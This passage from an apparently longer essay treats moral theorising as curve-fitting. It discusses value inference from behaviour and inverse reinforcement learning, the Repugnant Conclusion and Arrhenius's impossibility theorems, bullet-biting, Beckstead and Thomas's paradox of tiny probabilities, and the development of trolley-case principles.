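The ordinary account may not be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function together. Any such program contains enough information to produce the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy accounts need only that program and a few extra instructions, so they are among the simplest possible in any language that can express those instructions briefly.

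The reversed account comes from putting a minus sign in front of both parts. If −p is the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its opposite, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program's length, so the ordinary and reversed accounts are about equally simple. A machine choosing between them by simplicity alone would have no basis for helping the tenant keep promises rather than break them.

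Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account most people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the simplest ones, because it has to specify human irrationality in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how large this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate values from errors, and that reflective equilibrium is one attempt that remains underdefined and disputed.

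This conjecture can be disputed, because the ordinary account could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the tenant's behaviour. The argument may also prove too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and someone could construct a degenerate alternative with empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists everything that happens. Few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. But the result about minus signs does not depend on the conjecture. Any of the five accounts would predict the tenant's behaviour, but someone who wants to do what the tenant values has to choose between accounts that attribute opposite values to the tenant.

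Assuming that the person is perfectly rational only partly solves the problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that many different reward functions still produce the same behaviour, and that they can lead to different predictions when circumstances change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the first paper on inverse reinforcement learning, in 2000, already recognised this. Observing the same rational person in two sufficiently different environments can identify the rewards, up to a constant added to all of them. Observing more environments doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it arises even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

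Moral theorists face a similar problem when, like Hanson, they pair each set of principles with an account of error. Suppose a rule matches 17 of 20 verdicts and 15% of verdicts are wrong. The opposite rule, which permits whatever the first forbids and vice versa, matches only three verdicts. But if we assume instead that 85% of verdicts are wrong, the opposite rule has the same likelihood as the first, and it is just as simple. We reject it because we assume people judge correctly more often than not.

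Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative assumptions*. They think people must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Hardly anyone would dispute that verdicts are right more often than wrong. More people would dispute that resentment distorts our verdicts about landlords while sympathy improves our verdicts about friends, but a theorist needs assumptions this specific to decide which three of the 20 verdicts to give up.

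## Proofs that no theory fits every judgment, and the choice to accept counterintuitive results

A scientist who measures y twice at the same x and gets two different readings cannot draw a curve through both points, however many terms the equation has. Moral philosophers face the same problem when people are firmly convinced of several claims that cannot all be true. Adding exceptions does not help, because every consistent theory must reject at least one of the claims. The best-known examples come from *population ethics*, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

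### The argument for the Repugnant Conclusion

In 1984, Parfit described what he called the *Repugnant Conclusion*, the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Most people reject this, yet it follows from premises that seem obvious. In the example below, welfare measures how good a life is for the person living it, and negative numbers mean the life is bad for them.

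| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 people at 101 and 90 people at 10 | 1,910 | 19.1 |
| B | 100 people at 20 | 2,000 | 20 |

The argument uses three premises, which Carlsmith names as follows:

- *Benign Addition*: It makes an outcome better to improve everyone's life and also add people whose lives are worth living.
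- *Non-anti-egalitarianism*: If two outcomes contain the same number of people, and one has a higher total, a higher average and more equality, that one is better.
- *Transitivity*: When one outcome beats a second, and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third.

Benign Addition implies that A+ is better than A, because the original ten people gain and the other 90 have lives worth living. Non-anti-egalitarianism implies that B is better than A+, so Transitivity implies that B is better than A.

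The same step can be applied to B. Raising its 100 members to 20.2, adding 900 people at 2, and then leveling everyone to 4 gives 1,000 people with a total welfare of 4,000. Each round multiplies the population by ten and divides welfare per person by five. After six rounds in all, the population is 10 million people at 0.0064, and by Transitivity it is better than A.

Every theory must therefore reject one of the three premises or accept the conclusion. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total welfare, accepts the conclusion. Average utilitarianism rejects Benign Addition, since moving from A to A+ lowers the average from 100 to 19.1, but it also ranks the more crowded of Parfit's two hells as better.

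Critical-level theories subtract a threshold from each person's welfare and add up the results. With a threshold of 30, A scores 700 and B scores −1,000, so A ranks higher. But adding 90 people at 10 lowers the score by 1,800, while adding ten people in agony at −100 lowers it by only 1,300. The theory therefore ranks adding the people in agony as better, a result known as the *Sadistic Conclusion*. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) identifies rankings that avoid both conclusions and keep the standard axioms of population economics, but it also shows that stronger versions of the requirements to avoid them lead to new impossibilities.

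### Arrhenius's theorems

Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several general results of this kind. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) shows that any theory that ranks populations by welfare alone and meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. Some philosophers were willing to accept one of these, the Repugnant Conclusion, so in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) Arrhenius looked for a contradiction that would trouble them too.

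He started from what he calls the *Very Repugnant Conclusion*. This is the claim that, for any population of people with excellent lives and any number of people in torment, there is a better population made up of the tormented people and enough others with lives barely worth living. Total utilitarianism also implies this. For example, it ranks 1,000 people at welfare level −100 plus 10.2 million people at 0.01 above ten people at 100, because the totals are 2,000 and 1,000.

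Arrhenius's theorem concerns five conditions, stated here informally:

- *Egalitarian Dominance*: If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
- *General Non-Extreme Priority*: For some number n, giving n people excellent lives instead of barely good ones is at least as good as making one other person slightly better off.
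- *Non-Elitism*: If a group is large enough, having everyone at one level is at least as good as having one person slightly above it and the rest below it.
- *Weak Non-Sadism*: Some number of people in some bad condition is such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding them.
- *Weak Quality Addition*: Whoever else exists, some number of excellent lives is at least as good an addition as some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

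No ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions, even if it leaves some pairs unranked. The proof combines small trades into large ones. Non-Elitism concerns a single person whose welfare is slightly above the level the others could share. Arrhenius applies it repeatedly to show that a large enough gain in numbers can also outweigh the losses of many people far above that level.

The theorem assumes that a finite number of small steps connects any two levels of welfare. Some philosophers deny that such steps always exist, so they can hold that no number of barely good lives is worth one excellent life. They must then accept that somewhere on the way down from an excellent life to a barely good one, a tiny change, such as a few more seconds of mild pain, makes an enormous difference.

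Others do not share one of the convictions. Simon Knutsson objects that most of Arrhenius's theorems assume that a good theory must let gains for people who are already well off make up for someone else's suffering. The condition called General Non-Extreme Priority requires this when the one other person is suffering. Knutsson considers such trades immoral, so the theorems pose no problem for him. The proofs show that certain judgments conflict, but only people who make all of them have inconsistent data.

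### Deciding which judgment to give up

Someone who notices the conflict in the ten-person example can no longer be more than 75% confident in each of the three premises and in the denial of the Repugnant Conclusion. At least one of these four claims is false, so the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 100%.

Suppose that, before noticing the conflict, a person thought there was a 1% chance that Transitivity was false, a 5% chance that each of the other two premises was false, and a 20% chance that the denial of the Repugnant Conclusion was false. If the errors are independent and exactly one claim is false, Bayes's theorem gives a 68% chance that the denial is the false claim, 14% for each of the two premises and 3% for Transitivity. This person should probably accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who swaps the figures for the denial and Benign Addition should probably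 reject Benign Addition instead, and the proof gives no reason to prefer either person's figures.

The argument then depends on how reliable the feeling of repugnance is. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, give several reasons to doubt its reliability. People cannot picture very large numbers. They may imagine themselves as members of the populations being compared, which favours the population with better lives. They are bad at adding up many small amounts and may mistake lives "barely worth living" for bad ones.

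The 29 authors, who include Beckstead, agree on three claims. First, a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which in curve-fitting terms means that a theory does not have to pass through this one point. Second, the fact that many plausible principles imply the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. Third, other properties of a theory matter and may prove decisive. The authors do not endorse the conclusion, and they leave open whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour.

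They disagree about why. Some read the impossibility proofs as arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion, while others think that "a life worth living" is not well defined. They also argue that theories usually thought to avoid the conclusion have similar results when other people already exist. Suppose a million people already exist at welfare 0. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about 0.001, while adding ten million people at 1 raises it to about 0.91, so adding the ten million is better according to average utilitarianism.

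Some readers of an online announcement of the statement thought it relied on authority. One pointed out that nobody had surveyed the field, so 30 equally prominent philosophers might sign the opposite statement. Spears (2021), one of the signatories, replied that the statement takes a substantive position and that joint statements are common in other disciplines. The reader was right about the signatures, which are as selective a sample as the counterexamples a theory's critics collect, but the reasons for distrusting the intuition do not depend on how many people signed.

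A critic can also answer those reasons. Someone might understand the numbers and still object to a world where everyone is worse off than people could have been, just so that more people can exist.

### Bullet-biting as underfitting

Philosophers use the term *bullet-biting* for keeping a theory and accepting a conclusion of it that seems clearly wrong. Daniel Greco's essay *Biting Bullets* traces the phrase to soldiers who were given a bullet to bite during amputations without anaesthetic. In curve-fitting terms, a bullet-biter knowingly accepts a curve that misses some of the points. Whether this is underfitting depends on whether the judgments it misses were mistaken.

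The standard example is act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is always the one that produces the most well-being. A surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants and a healthy sixth patient whose organs would save them all. If the surgeon can kill the sixth in complete secrecy and nothing else would be affected, act utilitarianism requires the killing, which nearly everyone thinks would be murder.

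Now suppose a doctor has a limited supply of a drug, and can save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Most people think the doctor may save the five. In both cases, one option leaves five people alive and one dead, and the other leaves one alive and five dead. A theory based only on how well everyone fares must treat the two cases alike, so it can match only one of the verdicts. Adjusting its weights would not help, because it has no term for the difference between killing someone and failing to save them. It also has no term for what someone deserves or has been promised, except where these affect well-being.

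Act utilitarians can reply that real surgeons get caught and that frightened patients would then avoid hospitals. This reply gives the right answer in nearly every realistic case, but many people think it gives the wrong reason. On this view, killing the sixth patient is wrong because it would damage public trust in hospitals, not because the patient has any claim against being killed.

### Hanson's minimal morality

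In his blog post *Minimal Morality*, Hanson asks what people should believe if they expect very large errors in their moral intuitions. He argues that these errors are large because intuitions change with the wording of a case and differ between individuals and cultures. He adds that moral philosophers distrust everyone else's intuitions. He therefore keeps only the simplest consistent pattern, which is that it is usually fine for people to act to get what they want if nobody else cares. For example, someone who drops a pencil and wants it back may pick it up.

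Hanson infers from millions of such cases that an outcome is better the more each person wants it. He then uses standard arguments from economics to reach something close to economic efficiency, which favours whatever people would together pay most for. Rules such as "don't kill" and "don't lie" are included only as ways to get people what they want. Hanson notes that people usually justify these rules this way, and make exceptions when following a rule would stop many others from getting what they want. He concludes that we would have to trust our intuitions a good deal more before we had to move far from the minimal theory.

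The theory ignores almost every distinction that other moral theories draw. It counts disapproval as a preference like any other. If 1,000 neighbours would each pay $1 to stop a couple kissing in public, and the couple would pay $500 to continue, the efficient result is that the couple stop. The result is the same whether the neighbours are disturbed by noise or despise the couple's religion. Because the theory measures preferences by what people would pay, a rich person's whim can also count for more than something a poor person needs.

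One reader of the post objected that picking up a pencil is not a moral matter, so a moral principle should not rest on such cases. These cases do leave a gap in the data, because only one person cares about the outcome. They show that outcomes improve as that person gets more of what they want, but not how to weigh one person's wants against another's. Suppose one outcome satisfies two people to degrees 10 and 2, and another satisfies both to degree 5. Adding the numbers favours the first outcome, by 12 to 10, while multiplying them favours the second, by 25 to 20. Both rules fit the pencil example, but they disagree when people's interests conflict, which is when a moral theory is most needed.

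### The debate over Williamson

Greco, in an October 2025 review of Williamson's 2024 book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, called Williamson a "paradigmatic bullet biter". Williamson holds, for instance, that a single hair marks the boundary between being bald and not being bald, although nobody can know which hair. He argues in the book that many apparent counterexamples come from *heuristics*, mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes mislead, and that philosophers overfit when they build theories to accommodate the resulting judgments.

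Greco explains what a philosopher can gain by accepting counterintuitive results. On a standard model of belief, someone who learns that a die has landed on a prime number rules out everything except 2, 3 and 5, and should refuse any bet on 4. The model implies that people always see the logical consequences of what they believe, which is false. A philosopher can allow for ignorance by adding possibilities in which 4 is prime, but the model then predicts nothing about how the person will bet unless the philosopher stipulates each prediction separately. Greco prefers a model that explains some of the data, even if it gets the rest wrong, to one that explains none.

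He also reports that Williamson responds to the success of huge neural networks by saying that philosophers usually want understanding more than prediction. A reader of the essay thought rigid theories could be just as useless as flexible ones, because a precise boundary is of no use if nobody can find it.

A commenter on the philosopher Brian Leiter's post *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* raised another objection, accepting that speakers of a language make mistakes but arguing that these show up as local departures from competent use. When competent speakers regularly use a word in a certain way, a theory of its meaning should explain the pattern rather than dismiss it as a mistake. This objection is stronger for language than for ethics. How people use a word largely determines what it means, so it is hard for all of them to be wrong. But moral realists think a whole society can be wrong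 about slavery, so a robust pattern of moral verdicts might reflect either a real bend in the curve or a correlated error.

Another commenter suggested agnosticism. A geometer who doubts one of Euclid's axioms but knows of no other geometry could decline to believe any geometry until someone develops a better one. A philosopher can likewise decline both to accept a counterintuitive result and to add an exception to the theory. This works for beliefs but not always for actions. The surgeon can remain undecided between theories but still has to decide whether to operate, and can reasonably rely on the firm judgment that operating would be murder.

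### Alexander's refusal

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander refused to follow the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion in his 2022 review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Alexander's version starts with World A, which contains 5 billion people at happiness 100. World B adds 5 billion people at 80, and World C has all 10 billion at 95. Repeating these two steps leads to a vast population at happiness 0.01. Alexander finds each step persuasive, but he says the philosopher who presents them is like a mugger.

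He tentatively answers that adding people with lives below zero is always bad, and that adding people with positive but below-average lives is neutral or slightly bad. Calling the second kind of addition slightly bad is risky because the badness can add up. If each of those additions counts as −0.01 and a life of torture counts as −100, then adding 10,001 people with fairly good lives is worse than adding one person who is tortured.

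Alexander expects difficulties like this and says he would adopt other axioms. If every set of axioms led to a terrible result, he would refuse to extend them that far and would stay in World A. He imagines a series of 28 switches from that world, each apparently an improvement, that ends with seagulls pecking his eyes out, and says he would decline the first.

The length of the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion is little reason to doubt it. Length matters more when the steps are independent. If each of 28 independent steps is 97% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 43%. But each step towards the Repugnant Conclusion applies the same three premises. If the premises are true, the hundredth step is as safe as the first, and if one of them is false, the first step may already be a mistake. Alexander would do better to doubt a premise, and his tentative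 answer does reject one, Benign Addition.

Carlsmith agrees that an anti-realist is free to keep World A, but doubts that Alexander has fully faced the problem. In a follow-up, Alexander said he would leave this part of ethics vague until someone finds rules that violate his intuitions less blatantly. His position is consistent, since a person can know that one of several claims is false without knowing which. But if he holds all the convictions in one of Arrhenius's theorems and accepts the assumption about small steps, no future rules will satisfy them all.

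### When a theory can afford to miss

Accepting a counterintuitive result is most reasonable when the judgments a theory fails to fit share a suspect cause and rival theories fit no better. The Repugnant Conclusion comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. People's difficulty with large numbers could explain why it seems wrong in every variant, and the proofs show that each rival theory conflicts with something else that seems obvious. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is harder to accept. Difficulty with large numbers might explain why people undervalue the millions of barely good lives, but it does not explain their conviction that pleasant moments for some cannot make up for the torment of others.

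The surgeon's case differs from the earlier ones because the numbers, five and one, are easy to imagine, and no proof shows that every theory must conflict with the verdict. A theory that forbids killing the innocent matches the verdicts about both the surgeon and the drug without contradiction, although its defenders must then explain whether killing one person to save a million would be permissible.

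Act utilitarianism also conflicts with our verdicts on other subjects. It would require a sheriff to frame an innocent person if that were the only way to prevent a deadly riot, and the person in Ross's example to break a promise for one extra unit of good. Erik Hoel's essay *We owe the future, but why?* claims that utilitarianism leads to repugnant conclusions everywhere. If the verdicts about the surgeon, the sheriff and the promise each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, matching all three multiplies a rival theory's odds relative to act utilitarianism by 729. The factor is only 9 if a single cause would make all three wrong together.

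Utilitarians do propose such a cause. Killing, framing people and breaking promises nearly always do harm in ordinary life, so people learn to recoil from these acts, and still recoil in imaginary cases where the acts would do good. This explanation needs independent evidence, because otherwise the defenders of any theory could save it by naming a bias. A defender who needs a different bias for every judgment the theory doesn't fit is also overfitting, since each bias is an adjustable part of the account of error, just as each exception is in a moral rule.

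## Thought experiments far outside ordinary experience

Some arguments in ethics turn on choices nobody has ever faced, such as a choice between a village and a galaxy full of people. *Extrapolation* means applying a theory to cases unlike those it was fitted to, and a good fit to familiar cases gives little assurance that it will work. Suppose two theories assign different values to n good lives:

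V₁ = n

V₂ = 100(1 − e^(−n/100))

According to the first, every life adds the same amount. According to the second, each life adds a little less than the one before, and the total never reaches 100.

| Good lives | V₁ | V₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 63.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100.0 |

The functions nearly agree up to ten lives because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. If people's ratings of ten lives have a standard deviation of 1, it would typically take about 26 independent ratings to favour the right function by 20 to 1. Where two theories agree exactly, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the verdicts don't change the prior odds.

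One rating of 1,000 lives could be enough to tell which function is true, even with a standard deviation of 100, because the functions differ there by 900. But people who cannot picture 1,000 lives may rate them much like 100 lives, whichever function is true, and their ratings would then flatten out as V₂ does. Correlated error is therefore likely in the case that best separates the theories.

### Tiny chances of enormous goods

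The two functions also rank gambles differently. A gamble is usually valued by its *expected value*, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. V₁ ranks a one-in-a-million chance of creating 200 million good lives above creating 100 for certain. V₂ assigns 63 to creating 100 lives for certain and no more than 0.0001 to a one-in-a-million chance of creating any number of lives. But V₂ also ranks 1,000 lives for certain above a 99.9% chance of a trillion, because the first is worth 99.995 and the second 99.9.

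Beckstead argued in 2013 that every theory faces a choice like this. Beckstead and Thomas develop the argument in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) with a story in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

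Beckstead and Thomas name the three kinds of theory that remain:

- A *reckless* theory gives up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of some large enough finite good.
- A *timid* theory sometimes refuses to accept a tiny fall in probability, however much larger the payoff becomes.
- A *non-transitive* theory rejects Transitivity, so its rankings can run in a circle.

The proof assumes a theory that is not timid, so some larger payoff can compensate for each small fall in probability. A finite number of small falls leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, which makes the theory reckless.

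### What each option costs

A rescue example shows the problem with timidity. A mechanism has a 10% chance of operating, and if it operates, it saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, except that one time in 100 it will malfunction and save only 999. A second change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number saved in a malfunction to 998. Each change looks like a clear improvement. But after 1,000 of them, a malfunction saves nobody, so the mechanism offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people instead of a 10% chance of saving 1,000. A timid theory that ranks the original higher must reject at least one of the changes.

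If we use V₂ to value lives saved, we would accept the first change and reject the second. We would pass up a 9.9% chance of saving 90,000 more people to keep a 0.1% chance of saving one more. A defender could replace both 100s in the formula with a much larger number, but this would move the problem to larger populations. Beckstead considers asking a team of mathematicians to spend a month finding the biggest number they can and using that as the upper limit. He finds this unsatisfying and compares such crude fixes to badly patched software.

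Timid theories also make the value of what we do depend on what exists in places we cannot affect. Under V₂, creating 1,000 good lives adds almost 100 to the value of an otherwise empty universe, but only about 0.005 if a distant galaxy already contains 1,000 good lives.

Another way to be timid is to ignore extremely good or bad outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold, except to break ties. Beckstead and Thomas point out that 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would then be no better than one life with a probability just above it. And if the threshold were 10 in a million and value had no upper limit, then for any sure thing, an 11-in-a-million chance of something sufficiently good would still count as better.

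Reckless theories have trouble with the *St Petersburg gamble*. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The expected value is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which has no limit. The gamble is therefore worth more than any prize it can actually pay. A person who had just won a million units would swap them for a fresh play of the same game. Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem does not depend on calculating expected values. Any transitive reckless theory permits a gamble that is better than each of its own possible results, unless it denies that an option is at least as good as another when it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

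A non-transitive theory can match every verdict in the devil's story by ranking each ticket above the one before and the first above the last. But if the devil lays out all 50,001 tickets at once, each is worse than some other ticket, so the person cannot use the theory to decide which to take. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to accept non-transitivity, though they think someone could reasonably become more confident in it because of their argument.

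Suppose a person is unsure which function is right, so they weight V₁ at 1% and V₂ at 99% and add them. The combined function has no upper limit, so their choices are reckless rather than a compromise between the two. A million good lives, for example, score 10,099, of which V₁ contributes 10,000. Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version of this for people who treat moral uncertainty the way expected utility theory treats uncertainty about facts. They accept that someone could reasonably take the result as an objection to treating it that way.

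### Infinite quantities

Recklessness about finite goods leads to a fixation on infinite ones. Suppose a theory ranks a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite number of happy years above a certain century of them. An infinite number of happy years would be better still, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of that also ranks above the century. The same reasoning works for any finite good and any probability above zero. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants could either build a utopia or search for a way to create infinite value that almost certainly does not exist. Under a reckless theory, they should spend nearly everything on the search and continue after every failure, unless they became completely certain that success was impossible.

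Infinities also break simple sums even without a gamble. If the universe already contains infinitely many good lives, V₁ gives it an infinite total, and a billion more good lives leave that total unchanged. Now suppose infinitely many lives are worth +1 and infinitely many are worth −1. If we count them alternately, starting with a good one, the running total switches between 1 and 0. If we count two good lives for every bad one, it rises forever, and if we count two bad for every good, it falls forever. The lives are the same each time, and they have no natural order in which to count them.

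V₂ keeps the total finite, but if we extend it to infinitely many good lives, it assigns them a value of 100, hardly more than it assigns to 1,000 lives. Beckstead would rather set the value of an infinitely good outcome well above the limit for finite ones. That value is another adjustable parameter, and we could not determine its size from judgments about ordinary cases.

### The tails coming apart

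Moral theories may give the same advice about theft but disagree about cases involving infinity. *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (Alexander, 2018) takes its title from a statistical observation in Gregory Lewis's post *Why the tails come apart*. A scatter plot of two correlated quantities forms an ellipse. The ends of an ellipse are rounded, so the point furthest to the right is usually not the highest. For example, the baseball pitch that leaves the hand fastest is often not the one that crosses the plate fastest.

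Alexander applies this to words. A child might learn the word "happy" by being told that a rich man with a loving family is happy and a prisoner in constant pain is not. These examples do not settle whether happiness means satisfaction with one's life or frequent pleasant feelings. Two people could learn different meanings, agree about whether nearly everyone they meet is happy, and never notice the difference. But they would disagree about which countries are happiest, because Scandinavians rate their lives most highly while Latin Americans report the most positive emotion.

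Alexander thinks we learn morality in the same way. Nearly all moral systems approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor, because people fitted them all to the same ordinary cases. But with unlimited power to rearrange the universe, a utilitarian might fill it with rats on heroin, while a religious believer might have everyone sing hymns forever. He admits that correlated quantities are an imperfect comparison, because the man with the strongest arm still has a strong grip, whereas the believer would abhor the utilitarian's ideal universe. He also compares moral systems to lines on a map of San Francisco's railway, where several share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the region. He says his own moral sense tries to follow all the lines at once, so every destination past the junction repels him.

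The two functions above behave like this, but Alexander overstates how much moral theories agree about ordinary cases. Act utilitarianism and Ross's duties disagree about whether to break a promise for one extra unit of good, and moral theories also disagree about eating meat. His point holds best for theories that philosophers have adjusted to match common opinion.

### What to believe about remote cases

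In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare argued that upbringing gives people intuitions suited to the situations they are likely to meet, so a conflict between utilitarianism and those intuitions in a fantastic example counts for little against the theory. Beckstead and Thomas suggest two ways this could apply to the devil's tickets. People cannot grasp payoffs that size, and they may be unable to stop worrying that the offer is a trick or a hallucination, even though the story rules this out.

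However, a theory fitted to our verdicts about ordinary cases was, like our intuitions, formed on cases unlike these thought experiments. Distrusting our intuitions about cases involving a trillion lives gives us no reason to trust V₁ rather than V₂ about those cases. Hare had an answer to this, because he claimed to derive utilitarianism from the logic of words such as "ought", without relying on verdicts about cases. People who accept utilitarianism because it handles familiar cases well cannot give this answer.

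We could instead stop expecting much from theories at the extremes. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, replying to Beckstead and Thomas in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), argues that formal decision theory is a tool that stops working when values are huge. If it leads to paradox, he says, "so much the worse for formal decision theory", and people can do without it, as they did for most of history. But they would then have to rely on something else, and Beckstead objects that the paradoxes show our intuitions are inconsistent too. A person who trusts neither could stay away from the extremes by favouring options that rank well under many theories. This is sensible for anyone who can do it, but a government deciding how much to spend on preventing human extinction is already comparing enormous values and small probabilities.

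Beckstead himself uses different theories for different ranges of cases. He compares moral theories to software, which is most likely to fail on extreme inputs, in uses its authors never tested, and after someone has patched it without understanding the original fault. For finite outcomes, he adds up the value of each period of history and maximizes expected value, however small the probabilities. He assumes that whatever is best for humanity's long-term future also gives the best chance of achieving anything infinitely good. If that assumption fails, he switches to a timid theory to decide how much infinite outcomes should count. He finds recklessness about finite goods tolerable but is very disturbed by a theory that requires giving up a million good years for any chance of immortality, however small.

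The combination is inconsistent, as Beckstead says. He replies that physicists used Niels Bohr's inconsistent model of the atom for more than a decade because it explained more than its rivals. Mathematicians also kept using Georg Cantor's set theory after finding contradictions in it. The comparison supports using a flawed theory when nothing better exists. It helps less in deciding where to switch, because physicists can check each approximation by experiment, while Beckstead concedes that ethics has few external checks.

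The remaining view is that remote cases are worth studying because ordinary ones cannot distinguish between the theories. In *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011), the philosopher Jakob Elster examines two objections to using remote cases. One is that moral principles exist to guide action in this world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant. The other is that we cannot apply our intuitions to such cases.

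Powers's distinction between moral laws and moral models helps with the first objection. If a principle is supposed to explain what makes acts right in every possible case, a single genuine exception refutes it, however bizarre, but a story about the devil does not count against a model meant only to predict what is right in everyday life. It is harder to carry a lesson from an imaginary case to a real one. In *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, Dancy asks whether two cases must have the same answer if they share every feature that mattered in the first. A particularist would expect some further feature of the real case to make a difference, and Dancy thinks it hopeless to extract principles from imaginary cases and apply them to real ones.

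How far the second objection applies depends more on what the verdict relies on than on how strange the story is. Parfit's two hells are stranger than any real place, but the verdict on them relies only on what we know of ordinary suffering. The verdict on the devil's last ticket relies on a sense of how good 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years would be, which nobody has. Philosophers can sometimes avoid this problem by finding a smaller case with the same structure. For example, V₂ implies that we should not risk one life at odds of 1,000 to 1 for a 9.9% chance of saving 90,000 more people. This is better evidence against V₂ than anything it implies about 10⁸⁰ lives, because cities of 90,000 people exist and governments make decisions about their safety.

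## Trolley cases and experiments on the reliability of moral judgments

Trolley cases involve ordinary deaths and small numbers of people, usually one and five, so judging them doesn't require imagining anything like 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of happy life. Critics complain that philosophers have adjusted their principles to so many of these cases, one at a time, that the principles may now reproduce mistakes in the verdicts. Psychologists have put some of the same cases to thousands of people, including several hundred philosophers, so the evidence about which verdicts are unreliable is unusually good.

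### How the principle grew

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may do so. The simplest principle that fits this judgment is that we may kill one person to save five. The case of the surgeon who could kill a patient for organs is a counterexample to that principle, and so is the footbridge case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path.

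The traditional *Doctrine of Double Effect* accounts for both cases by holding that harming someone as a means to a good end is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a side effect. The surgeon and the person on the footbridge need the victim's body to save the others, whereas the bystander at the switch could save them even if the side track were empty.

Thomson's loop case is a problem for this clause. The side track curves round and rejoins the main track on the far side of the five. If the side track were empty, the trolley would go round and kill them anyway, so they survive only because it hits the one person and stops. The bystander therefore needs the trolley to hit the one in order to save the five, yet Thomson thought that a few extra metres of track could not make turning the trolley wrong. In 1985 she proposed a different principle, under which we may turn a threat to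 five people into a threat to one, provided that the means we use infringe no serious right of the one.

In Kamm's Tractor cases, which Powers quotes, both the trolley and a deadly tractor are heading for the five. In the first version, the turned trolley hits a person whose body then stops the tractor. In the second, the trolley presses a switch as it turns away, which stops the tractor, and hitting the person plays no part in the rescue. Kamm's own principle is, roughly, that a smaller harm is permissible if it results from the greater good, but not if we need the harm to produce that good. She allows an exception for harm that only stops a danger created by the rescue itself, as in the loop.

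The table gives a simplified version of how the clauses build up, using Thomson's verdict on the loop and Kamm's on the tractors.

| Case | Verdict | What the principle now needs |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Permissible | We may kill one to save five |
| Footbridge | Wrong | … unless we need the harm to the one in order to save the five |
| Loop | Permissible | … except when we are diverting a threat |
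| Tractor | Wrong | … and need the harm only against a danger that the diversion creates |
| Tractor II | Permissible | Nothing new, because nobody needs the harm |

The finished principle has four parts and fits five verdicts. Two of the parts depend on the verdict about the loop case. If that verdict is mistaken and turning the trolley there is wrong, the two-part principle from the footbridge row fits every case in the table. It forbids turning the trolley in the first Tractor case, where we need the person's body, and allows it in the second, where we don't.

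### Error-fragility and Powers's four harms

One wrong verdict can therefore have lasting effects on a theory. Williamson finds this error-fragility in methods that drop a theory at the first counterexample. Philosophers who work on trolley cases more often amend a principle than discard it, but an amendment can also preserve a mistake. If the loop verdict is wrong, the exception made for it is spurious, and the first Tractor case was invented to refine that exception.

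Philosophers have some protection against individual slips, because a verdict usually becomes standard only if most people working on the subject find it persuasive. Williamson compares this to repeating an experiment. But repetition does not expose an error caused by a mental shortcut everyone uses. He doubts that more care would help, since philosophers have pondered the standard cases for decades and may be using the faulty shortcut to check its own results. He recommends methods that let people find errors afterwards, such as comparing the results of different kinds of argument.

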